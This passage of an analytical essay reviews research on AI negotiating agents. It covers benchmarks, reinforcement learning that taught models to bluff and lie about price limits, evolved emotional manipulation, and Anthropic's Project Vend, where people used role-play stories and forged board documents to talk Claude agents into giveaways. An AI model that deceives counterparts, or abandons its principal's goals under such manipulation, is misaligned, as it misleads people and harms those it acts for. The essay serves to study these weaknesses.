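| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% | 62 |
| Rule conceding 30% | 99.9% | 39% | 63 |
| Rule conceding 1% | 92.2% | 30% | 58 |

Doubao closed slightly more deals than Claude Opus 4.6 but would have sold our good for about 10 less. A company that counted only closed deals would miss the difference in price. The models gave away profit but rarely sold at a loss, because they almost never made a deal when no price suited both sides.

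The rule that conceded 1% at a time did worse than the one that conceded 30%, even in the negotiations that ended in a deal. The reason isn't obvious, since a seller that hardly moves should at least get good prices when it sells. But the result suggests that a company can't fix a soft negotiator just by making it stubborn.

### What the words add

TERMS-Bench can also separate words from offers. The program first chooses an action and a price, then a mood and a posture (conceding, holding or applying pressure). GPT-5.2 writes a message to match, which never changes the action or the price.

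Each version of the program whose messages reflect its real stance is paired with one whose messages reveal little. All 13 models earned less when the messages were informative, even though learning that a counterpart is conciliatory should help a model by letting it hold out for more. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points of the available gain for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically distinguishable from zero for nine models. For our seller facing a flexible buyer, the loss would be 0.5 to 3.8 per sale.

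This is the clearest evidence that models yield to words alone, but it is weaker evidence that they reward insistence. According to Zhang and colleagues, friendly messages led models to concede too much, and pressure made their behaviour brittle. The comparison combines friendly, firm and threatening messages, so it can't show how much of the loss came from firmness. The messages also reflected the program's real stance, whereas a bluffer would choose whichever message worked best.

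Most models earned least against an "adversarial" version of the program, which bargained harder, sent messages that applied pressure and was more often aggressive. Because these traits were combined, the result doesn't show whether the offers or the messages lowered the models' earnings.

In a version that used real products and their Amazon price histories, the loss from informative messages was smaller for all 11 models tested, typically by about 4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a public reference price partly protects a model from overreacting to messages. If so, companies could easily provide some of that protection by giving their negotiator a price list. But the range of prices that suited both sides was also much narrower in this version, which may explain part of the reduction.

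Zhang and colleagues also tested models that were given the exact probabilities of the counterpart's hidden characteristics after every round, as a perfect reasoner would have calculated them. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best possible policy, and 18% for Grok 4.20. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the information than without it. For our seller, a prompt stating "only 30% of buyers who claim a limit of 60 are telling the truth" might therefore change very little, because the model may still concede even when it has the correct odds.

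### When both sides are models

Many studies have models bargain with each other. This is closer to how companies may use them, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because a change in the outcome could come from either side.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports the most detailed of these tests, with 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), while the seller thinks both are equally likely. The two have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

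A buyer with high demand may want to claim that it is low, a bluff much like "60 is my limit". But a buyer who says demand is low also has to order less. With the study's numbers, the best order creates a total gain of about 2,161 when demand is high and 961 when it is low. If the seller always splits the gain equally, an honest buyer with high demand earns about 1,080. A buyer who pretends that demand is low gets 40 units for about 1,680, resells them for 2,400 and earns only 720. Lying would earn the buyer more only if their share of the gain were below about 20%. The order size therefore gives the seller some evidence of demand that the buyer's words can't, much as a willingness to wait does in Cramton's model.

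Liang and Xu compared the models' behaviour with what fully rational parties would do. Models negotiating against themselves reached a deal in 98.9% of cases, but took almost three rounds on average, whereas fully rational parties would average 1.25. The weakest model from each company accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, although the prompts told them to reject such contracts. The middle tier did so in 0.6% of cases, and the strongest models never did. A simple profit check can prevent these losses, but it won't stop a model from giving away most of the profit it could have made.

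When each model played against itself, the division of the gain depended heavily on the model's developer. Buyers got 70% of the gain on average with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's Gemini models and 40% with OpenAI's. When the flagship models of different companies met, Gemini got 67% as buyer and 48% as seller, while Qwen got only 27% as seller. A company that uses such a model for sales could lose a lot of money even if no buyer bluffs.

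To find out how much talk matters, Liang and Xu repeated the negotiations with numerical offers only. For GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, so talking had helped the seller. The buyer's share fell for Google's two stronger models, where talking had helped the buyer. Because neither side could talk, the comparison can't show which messages mattered or whether any of them were insistent.

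Liang and Xu also told both agents, as a fact, how patient each side was. These settings accounted for 90% of the variation that the design explained in how the agents divided the gain. In a real negotiation, an agent would usually have only the other agent's word for its side's patience, and "I'm in no hurry" is as easy to say as "60 is my limit". A company can choose how patient its agent should act, however much delay would hurt the company. Liang and Xu didn't test false claims about patience, so we don't know whether models would believe them.

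*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 games and 30 models, finds that more capable agents create more value and also extract more from weaker ones. Liang and Xu found a similar pattern among OpenAI's models. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2% when GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer. The pattern did not hold across companies, since Qwen's flagship is a capable model but was the weakest seller. A company therefore has to test its negotiator in the role it will play to know how exploitable it is.

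### Opening prices and the pace of concessions

Cosentino and colleagues recorded models' reasoning as well as their offers to examine what the models react to. A buyer and a seller, both played by Qwen3-235B, bargained over ten terms of a car purchase, including price, car model and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both also received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

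The sellers understood the lists but used them badly. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal contract, the seller's average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402 when it was informed, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior received almost the same price as those who didn't.

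The prompts may have encouraged this. They told both sides that "any deal above your reservation value is better than no deal", that the other side had hard limits, and that if it kept rejecting certain terms, "you may be outside their feasible range". Models were thus instructed to treat repeated refusals as evidence of a constraint, a concession policy that rewards insistence. Many companies could write something similar with good intentions. Since both roles received the same advice, it can't explain by itself why the Qwen sellers conceded more than the buyers. But the experiment doesn't show how accommodating the models would have been without it.

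The researchers found that the final price depended heavily on the opening one in 123 negotiations over a sedan. However, they didn't assign the opening prices at random. Sellers who opened high may also have conceded slowly, so some of the apparent anchoring could be a response to firm offers.

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the cause by instructing sellers to use anchoring, and found that it influenced models much as it influences people. But a seller told to anchor might also defend its opening price more stubbornly. Ruling this out would require keeping the later offers the same, as in the fourth version of the test above.

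The two habits call for different remedies. For example, one seller might always settle halfway between the two opening offers, while another takes 10 off its price after every refusal. If both open at 100, a buyer who opens at 20 and refuses four times gets a price of 60 from each. If the buyer opens at 60 instead, the first seller charges 80 and the second still charges 60 after four refusals. The first seller needs to stop reacting to opening offers, and the second needs to stop lowering its price just because the buyer refuses.

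The full sequence of offers can show which habit a seller has. *LLM Rationalis?* fits an S-shaped curve, the hyperbolic tangent, to these sequences to compare people with four models. Its two measures are burstiness, which captures the timing of concessions, and the Concession-Rigidity Index, which captures how rigid the offers are. Suppose two sellers both go from 100 to 60 over ten rounds. One comes down by 4 each round, while the other holds at 100 for nine rounds and drops by 40 in the last. Both charge the same price, but the second seller's customers will learn to hold out until the end.

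The study found that people adapted smoothly to the situation, while models tended to start at an extreme and move toward a fixed point, regardless of which side had more bargaining power. This doesn't fit the idea that models give in whenever someone pushes, because a model that moves toward the same price whatever its counterpart does is ignoring insistence. Buyers could still exploit such a model by learning its final price and waiting for it, but they would gain nothing from claiming a limit. The study also included negotiations conducted with numbers alone, which in principle makes it possible to check whether words change the pace of concessions.

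### When firmness costs deals

The largest collection of negotiations between AI agents gives more mixed evidence about firmness. It comes from a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Liang and Xu report 182,812 negotiations and 286 participants. The organisers, Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT, measured how warm and how dominant each agent was.

Warm agents reached deals more often and left their counterparts more satisfied. When there were several issues to trade, this helped them create more value and get more of it. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more. Prompt injection (planting instructions in a message to hijack the other agent) also worked, but that is a security flaw unrelated to insistence.

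Dominant agents did not win easily, as they should have if models always rewarded firmness, because a better price is worthless without a deal. Suppose two sellers each have a cost of 40. The dominant one gets an average price of 85 but reaches a deal only 70% of the time, while the warm one gets 78 and reaches a deal 90% of the time. The dominant seller earns an average of 45 × 0.7 = 31.5 per negotiation and the warm one earns 38 × 0.9 = 34.2. The dominant seller would come out ahead only if it closed more than 76% of its negotiations.

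Looking only at completed deals can also make firmness seem more persuasive than it is. Suppose half of all sellers will accept no less than 60, and the other half no less than 80. A dominant buyer who values the good at 100 always offers 60, so they buy only from the first group. An accommodating buyer pays 60 to the first group and 80 to the second, or 70 on average. The dominant buyer seems to have bargained the price down by 10, but no seller conceded anything. When failed negotiations are included, the dominant buyer gains an average of 20 per negotiation, compared with 30 for the accommodating buyer.

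The competition is good evidence that dominance is risky overall. It is much weaker evidence about whether models give in to dominance, because dominance covers offers, openings and tone together, and the people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. The competition is still a useful corrective to tests in which firmness has little chance to fail because the counterpart almost always settles.

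Rejected offers matter less under other bargaining rules. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several leading language models and custom-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents earned the most, even though others often rejected their aggressive proposals. The language models were more conservative and earned about as much as people did.

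These games have several players and continue over time, so a rejection probably does less harm than it does when two parties have one chance to agree. An agent that asks for a gain of 40 and succeeds 30% of the time earns an average of 12 from a single attempt, less than one that asks for 20 and always succeeds. If it can make up to three attempts, each with the same chance, it has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once and earns about 26 on average. A customer whose AI agent can phone the company again tomorrow at almost no cost is in a similar position.

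## What training for profit teaches AI negotiators

A company can also train a model to bargain by having it negotiate thousands of times and rewarding it for the profit it makes. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in its more profitable negotiations. The model may learn to bluff or stand firm without being told to, if the other side gives in when it does.

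### How a reward can favour bluffing

Suppose a model plays the flexible buyer in our example, and the seller drops the price to 60 if the buyer says "60 is my limit". GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model attempt the same negotiation several times and compares the results. In 4 of 16 attempts, the model happens to make the claim and pays 60, while in the other 12 it pays 100.

One version of the algorithm ranks the attempts from 1 (worst) to 16 (best), with tied attempts sharing their average rank. Each bluff gets 14.5, each honest attempt gets 6.5, and the average rank is 8.5. The algorithm therefore pushes the model towards each bluff with a weight of 6 and away from each honest attempt with a weight of 2. Only the order matters, so a bluff that saved the buyer 1 would get the same push as one that saved 40.

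If the seller ignores the claim, all 16 attempts earn the same whether or not they include it, so training neither encourages nor discourages bluffing. A model that learned to bluff against soft sellers could easily go on bluffing against firm ones.

### An early case of learned insistence

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls with a partner who valued them differently. Each side could score up to 10 points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people, which left them too willing to compromise. The researchers then trained a network to score more points against a fixed copy of the imitator. They also let it plan by simulating how the conversation might end after each of ten possible messages.

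| Negotiator | Partner | Deals reached | Points per deal | Points per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | People | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Trained, with planning | People | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| Trained, with planning | Imitator | 94.4% | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The networks trained to score points tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. Nobody had told them to insist, but insisting worked well against the imitator. People, however, often walked away with nothing instead of giving in. With human partners, the trained network got more from each deal than the imitator had, but it failed to reach a deal so often that its average score didn't improve. Its partners averaged 4.2 points, down from 5.8 with the imitator.

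The networks also seemed to feign interest in things they didn't want. In one dialogue, only the two hats were worth anything to the network. It first asked for everything except the ball, then said it needed the hats and its partner could have the rest. Giving up four worthless books looked like a concession, and the network got all 10 of its points. A buyer could try something similar on our seller by demanding free delivery they don't need, then dropping the demand in return for a lower price.

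Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this and called them learned deception. They didn't report how common such cases were, though, and a network that opens by asking for almost everything would sometimes seem to be feigning interest. Later researchers have used the same game to study how language models mislead each other about what items are worth, as in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025).

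### Untrained models that did better by knowing less

*Used Car Salesbots?* compares modern language models before and after training. The models bargained over groceries such as rice and soap for up to six rounds, and there was always a price that suited both sides. In each round, the buyer and seller each sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

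Five untrained models each played 320 negotiations against themselves. In a quarter of these, both sides knew each other's reservation price, and in another quarter neither did. In the rest, only the buyer or only the seller knew the other's. Game theory predicts that a party who knows the other's limit and keeps its own private should get most of the gain. With all five models, that party got less than half of it.

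| Model | Seller's share when only the seller knew both limits | Buyer's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

At these rates, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with our cost of 40 would sell for about 57 if it knew the buyer would pay up to 100. If the buyer knew both limits and the seller knew only its own, the same model would sell for about 81.

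The researchers attribute the result to the informed party conceding towards an anchor set by the uninformed one. In one passage of their results, they mistakenly reverse the roles, describing the uninformed party as credulous and as the one who made the concessions. But their figures show the uninformed party getting the larger share, and they return to the first explanation in their conclusion. Anchoring is plausible, but they haven't shown that it was the cause, because they didn't vary the opening offers while keeping everything else the same.

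The informed parties also tried to mislead. GPT-5.2 rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the speaker's own interest). When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which means misleading claims but few direct lies.

Some negotiators also lied directly. In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller said it couldn't go below $2.30 when its true limit was $1.32. The buyer paid $2.30, which gave the seller about three quarters of the gain. But on average, misleading claims didn't bring informed parties a larger share. Against untrained models, an extreme offer may work better than a false claim about a limit.

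### Training one side for profit

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off to save computing power. They rewarded it with its share of the gain, or zero if there was no deal, and kept its opponent fixed. They used GRPO and a similar algorithm called CISPO, which limits the size of each update differently. They trained each side in the situation where it knew both limits and its opponent didn't, and the table gives the results for that situation.

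| Trained side | Algorithm | Price change as a share of the gain | Price change in our example | Change in honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −27 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −28 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | +21 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | +28 | −0.72 |

These shifts are large enough that the seller trained with CISPO pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers would on average have been better off with no deal. In our example, a buyer who values the good at 100 would pay about 101.5. A sensible buyer would never agree to this, and a company could prevent it with a simple check that rejects any price above the limit. The result is a reason to worry about weak models without such a check, but it doesn't show that training can make a seller irresistible.

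Training also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. As a result, the CISPO seller's average profit rose less than the GRPO seller's, even though the CISPO seller charged more. When neither side knew the other's limit, which is closer to our seller's situation, both trained sellers earned less than the untrained one.

The size of these profit changes is uncertain because, in the situation the sellers trained for, the reported changes in the two sides' average earnings don't add up to the change in the deal rate. They should, because the two sides' shares add up to the whole gain whenever they trade.

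The trained models' honesty scores fell even though honesty was not part of the reward. Some of the drop may be due to how the judge scored them. In the CISPO runs that trained only the buyer, the seller's honesty score also fell by about 0.1 in two conditions, although the seller hadn't changed.

Dishonesty also doesn't seem essential to getting a better price. Training the CISPO buyer on its actual share of the gain instead of its rank still lowered the price by 0.40, compared with 0.46 before, but the drop in honesty halved, from 0.36 to 0.18. This would make sense if most of the price change came from the offers.

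### Bland messages and hard offers

A negotiation over a 5 kg bag of salt shows the difference between making firm offers and using firm language. The buyer's maximum was $6.17 and the seller's minimum was $4.52. Before training, the buyer immediately offered its full $6.17, the seller asked for $5.50, and they traded at $5.84. After a model trained by bargaining with itself in both roles, the buyer opened at $5.50 and the seller at $7.00. They traded in the next round at $6.50, above the buyer's maximum.

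The opening messages hardly changed with training. The seller still talked about finding a fair price that suited both sides. The trained seller didn't mention its costs or a minimum price in that message, and it asked for more than the buyer could afford.

A company that searched its transcripts for phrases such as "60 is my limit" would miss this kind of firmness. The judge still gave the trained seller an honesty score of 0. The seller may have lied in the second round, but the judge may also have treated the inflated price itself as dishonest. If the judge often did this, the falling honesty scores partly reflect tougher offers.

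This joint training is also the study's only test of what happens when both sides learn. Prices moved in the seller's favour and fewer negotiations ended in a deal, though the researchers might have expected an even split because the model was playing against itself.

The paper's main text reports a loss of up to 14% of the total available gain. The detailed results link that figure to the jointly trained model selling to an untrained buyer. When both sides were trained models, the loss was about 7% or 8% in the worst conditions. In our example, where a sale to a flexible buyer creates a gain of 60, this would be a loss of 4 to 5 per negotiation.

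### A buyer trained against an ordinary seller

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes more extensive training of a single role. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 buyer against a fixed copy of the same model, which acted as the seller and couldn't sell below cost. The two bargained for up to six turns over 802 products from Amazon. The buyer's reward was

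(budget − price) / |budget − cost|,

or zero if there was no deal. If it offered more than its budget or broke the required format, it got −1. With our numbers, a flexible buyer who paid 60 would get 40/60, or 0.67, and one who paid 100 would get nothing. The rewards are "verifiable" because a program can calculate them from the final price, without a person or another model having to judge the conversation. The buyer's claims remain as unverifiable to the seller as before.

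Training lasted 60 iterations, each with 512 negotiations. The researchers divide the changes into four phases:

- **Iterations 0–12:** The buyer learned to open with much lower offers. Before training, it had opened close to its budget.
- **Iterations 12–20:** Its opening offers became so low that many negotiations ended without a deal. Conversations grew longer as both sides kept refusing.
- **Iterations 20–30:** It raised its opening offers slightly and reached more deals.
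- **Iterations 30–60:** It lowered its opening offers again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

The researchers attribute the last phase to better persuasion. One of their transcripts, about a bottle of cologne, partly supports this. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50, then revealed that $56 was its maximum and paid it. The trained buyer opened at $10, went up to $25, then offered $30 and said it could go no higher. The seller accepted, noting in its private reasoning that the buyer had "capped their offer at $30" and that accepting avoided the risk of losing the deal.

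This is almost exactly the bluff in our example. A buyer who could pay $56 claimed a limit of $30, and a seller with no way to check the claim treated it as a reason to concede. But the seller had said in its first reply that it couldn't go below $30, so it might have accepted that price without the claim. The $10 opening may have mattered too.

The buyer may not have discovered its tactics on its own. Its prompt included a sample message in which a shopper says their budget is tight and asks to pay $10. The trained buyer opened with almost the same words and the same price for a product listed at $70. Training seems to have strengthened a bluff that the researchers had put in the prompt. They also didn't test the trained buyer without its messages, so we don't know how much of its success came from persuasion rather than from patiently making low offers.

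On 128 products held out of training, the buyer captured 84% of the available gain when it reached a deal, compared with 24% before training. In our example, the price for a flexible buyer would fall from about 86 to about 50. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, the best of the other buyers, would pay about 74.

The trained buyer's average reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41 against a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had never encountered. This was still more than twice what GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the same seller. Much but not all of the trained buyer's advantage therefore depended on having a soft opponent like the one it trained against.

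### Why stubborn sellers do well against the trained buyer

The researchers also told the seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer. The table shows each side's average result, counting failed negotiations as zero. The sellers' shares are calculated from the deal rates and the buyers' rewards, since the two sides divide the whole gain whenever they trade.

| Seller's manner | Deals with trained buyer | Trained buyer's share | Seller's share | Deals with GPT-5.4 buyer | GPT-5.4 buyer's share | Seller's share |
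|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 77% | 15% | 92% | 40% | 52% |
| Begging | 77% | 70% | 7% | 89% | 38% | 51% |
| Insulting | 73% | 50% | 23% | 64% | 23% | 41% |
| Unyielding | 40% | 12% | 27% | 7% | 3% | 4% |

Begging did not help sellers against either buyer. The researchers suggest that general-purpose models concede to begging out of "artificial empathy", but GPT-5.4's share barely fell when sellers begged.

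The researchers emphasise that, against the unyielding seller, their buyer captured more than eight times as large a share of the gain as the best alternative (13.3% compared with 1.6%). In their detailed results, however, GPT-5.4 captured 3.4%, which reduces the advantage to about four times. Either way, the trained buyer earns little from such a seller. In our example, it would earn an average of about 7, compared with 46 from an ordinary seller.

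The results for sellers are more worrying. A seller who refuses to budge earns almost nothing against GPT-5.4, because GPT-5.4 rarely makes a deal with it. Against the trained buyer, the same seller earns 27% of the gain, nearly twice as much as an ordinary seller. The trained buyer made six times as many deals with unyielding sellers as GPT-5.4 did, and accepted about a third of the gain in each.

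Sellers who learned from their results would therefore have a reason to become stubborn, much as greedy bargainers do in Ellingsen's model. A company that tested this buyer only against ordinary sellers would see excellent results and miss the problem.

The instruction to be unyielding changed both the seller's offers and its language. The results show that these changes together can be profitable against this buyer, but not that stubborn language alone would be.

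### Adversaries that evolve

Another way to find a negotiator's weaknesses is to evolve opponents against it. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with buyers that expressed seven emotional states, including anger, sadness and a neutral state. Each policy set the buyer's probability of moving from one emotion to another between turns, and a prompt such as "You feel angry" then shaped its next message. The researchers kept the policies that won the largest discounts quickly, recombined and randomly changed them, and tested the results again.

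The sellers were GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. In a test of how many rounds of evolution were needed, buyers negotiated 11.4% off the seller's opening price after one round and 41.7% off after five. Five more rounds brought no further improvement.

Some sellers also gave larger discounts to buyers who stayed angry or disgusted throughout, without any evolution. GPT-5-mini was especially responsive to these emotions, DeepSeek responded more to sadness and fear, and Gemini was fairly resistant. A model can express anger without giving anything up, so discounts for anger resemble rewards for insistence. However, the emotional prompts may have changed the buyers' offers as well as their tone, and negotiations with negative emotions broke down more often.

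Long and colleagues never let the sellers learn, and they tested the evolved buyers against the same sellers the buyers had evolved against. The experiment therefore shows that someone can find an effective emotional strategy against a fixed negotiator within a few rounds, but not how long the strategy would work once sellers noticed it. The "population" was a set of candidate strategies for one buyer, rather than many buyers sharing a market.

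Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied agents competing for contracts. Each agent described its abilities to a client that couldn't check them, then rewrote its own instructions after seeing the result. When the researchers allowed deception, the share of contracts Qwen3-Max won rose from 12% to 56%, and its bids contained more false claims. Even before this, without explicit permission to deceive, every model made at least one false claim in at least 84% of its single-message bids.

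The researchers describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can beat once nearly everyone uses it. Their experiment can't establish this, because each agent revised its instructions only once and the client never learned to doubt what it heard. Bluffing would also keep working on our seller if it could never learn. The experiment does show that a single round of feedback can be enough for an agent to get better at making claims its listener can't check.

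*EpiAgent* (2026) comes a little closer to training against varied opponents. It trains a small model through self-play in a two-player bargaining game, with three personas that encourage different negotiating styles. This could make an agent less dependent on the habits of a single partner, but three personas provide far less variety than a real market.

### The missing population experiment

No study has yet shown insistence spreading through a large population of AI agents. The studies above train one side against a fixed opponent, have one model bargain with itself, or let agents revise their instructions once. The theoretical account of how bluffing spreads requires many buyers and sellers who meet repeatedly and learn from the results.

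The amount of computation needed may be one reason nobody has done this. Each main training run in *Used Car Salesbots?* used up to 192 hours of computing time on high-end graphics processors. Training 100 separate agents in the same way could take 19,200 hours, even with a small model that doesn't reason before it answers.

Letting agents rewrite their instructions, as Ying and colleagues did, would be much cheaper. Researchers could set up the market in our example, match buyers with sellers at random, and let both sides revise their instructions after every few deals. They could measure the share of flexible buyers who claim a limit of 60 and see whether sellers stop conceding once it passes 21%.

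## AI agents bargaining over real goods and money

Anthropic has several times put its Claude models in charge of real goods and money. In the first trials, the customers were people, who could learn which tactics worked and tell each other. In later trials, AI agents bargained on both sides.

### An office shop that kept giving discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in 2025 in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It was told to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves and secretly played the wholesaler.

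The customers were Anthropic employees who knew they were dealing with Claude, and many tried to make it misbehave. They cajoled Claudius into issuing many discount codes. It also gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

Employees also asked for sensitive items and instructions for making harmful substances, and Claudius refused, so it could resist some kinds of pressure. Anthropic speculates that training the model as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant ordinary requests. A model trained this way probably treats a request for a cheaper snack as harmless.

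The trial is good evidence that people can talk an AI seller into discounts, but it isn't clear how much they relied on insistence, because Anthropic doesn't quote the messages. Claudius also let many customers reduce prices it had already quoted, based on discounts it had given before. If they argued that it was only fair to give them the same discounts as everyone else, Claudius could in principle have checked whether others had received them.

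Once the seller has accepted 60 from one buyer who kept bluffing, every later buyer can truthfully say that somebody else paid 60. This doesn't show what the new buyer can afford, but a seller who wants to seem fair may find it harder to refuse than an unsupported claim.

One employee questioned why Claudius offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. The discount was effectively a price cut for nearly everyone. If our seller took 25% off for everyone, it would charge 75 and still lose all its constrained buyers, so its profit would fall from 42 per buyer to 0.7 × 35 = 24.5.

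Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. The announcement did not bind Claudius, so customers had no reason to stop asking. They may not have needed to persuade it again. Anthropic reports that learning and memory were substantial problems, so Claudius may have lost track of its decision.

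Soft bargaining does not account for all of the fall in the shop's net worth, from about $1,000 to under $800. The steepest drop came when Claudius, after quoting prices without doing any research, bought a lot of metal cubes to sell at a loss. It also missed profits even when nobody was haggling. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

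### Newer models and a manager

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the next phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop as Claudius. The agent now had customer records, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had better tools for researching prices. Anthropic also prompted it to check costs and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, instead of immediately naming a low price. Anthropic didn't train the model as a shopkeeper or add new defences against manipulation. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare.

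Claudius also got a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions. Afterwards, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half.

These figures make the shop look much firmer than it was. Seymour refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant giving up all the revenue in question. A shop that granted 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 each month, for example, would give up $300. If discounts then fell by 80% and refunds tripled, it would give up $340.

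Anthropic concludes that the business may have started to make money despite its chief executive, Seymour. Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A company that has one copy of a model approve another copy's concessions may therefore gain little protection.

The mandatory checks seem to have helped more, and Anthropic also credits better prompts with curbing unwise discounts. But the employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals and moved on to other tricks. For example, if they asked for discounts a third as often and Claudius's approval rate fell to 60% of its earlier level, the number of discounts would fall by 80%, mostly because customers asked less. Anthropic doesn't report how often people asked, so we can't tell how much firmer Claudius became.

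Claudius still accepted claims without evidence. During a vote on a name for the new manager, one employee said that their entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed them. It then announced that the colleague who had suggested the name was the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in.

### The newsroom trial

In November 2025, Anthropic gave both versions of the shop to The Wall Street Journal to test them on customers it didn't control. Joanna Stern, a journalist at the newspaper, says in an account republished by To Vima that the first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, kept strictly to its rules while only a handful of colleagues were using it, before nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel.

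One reporter spent hours trying to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. After more than 140 messages, it declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another journalist told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. All prices dropped to zero. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

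The 140-message exchange comes closest to insistence, although it combined persistence with an elaborate story, and either could have made Claudius give in. That was a lot of effort for one person to get a free snack, but everyone in the newsroom stood to benefit, and 140 messages spread over 70 colleagues is two each. In our example, no flexible buyer would spend effort worth 100 to save 40. But if one success lowered the price for ten of them, they would save 400 together.

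After about a week, the newsroom switched to a second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while, Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet vending machine returned with a PDF purporting to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun. She added fake meeting notes saying the board had suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. After the two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted the supposed decision, and everything was free again.

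If a customer now has to forge documents where a made-up rule used to be enough, that is some improvement. But Stern describes the board document as obviously AI-generated, so it probably took little effort to produce. A customer who can forge a rival's bill as easily could also get a discount from a seller that asks for evidence first.

The newsroom tried each version only once, and the reporter had a week's practice before she took on the second, so the trial can't show how much the new model or the manager helped. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals as its conversation history filled up. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the models it offers to Claude's users.

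There is less evidence from outside these trials. In February 2026, the owner of a British shop said a customer had talked the shop's chatbot into an 80% discount, but the owner's account is the only source for this.

### Agents trading for their owners

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace where AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. For one week in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for them. Each employee had a $100 budget, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about their goods, their prices and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then traded on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods.

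Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once, but only one was real. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants learned which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after completing a survey.

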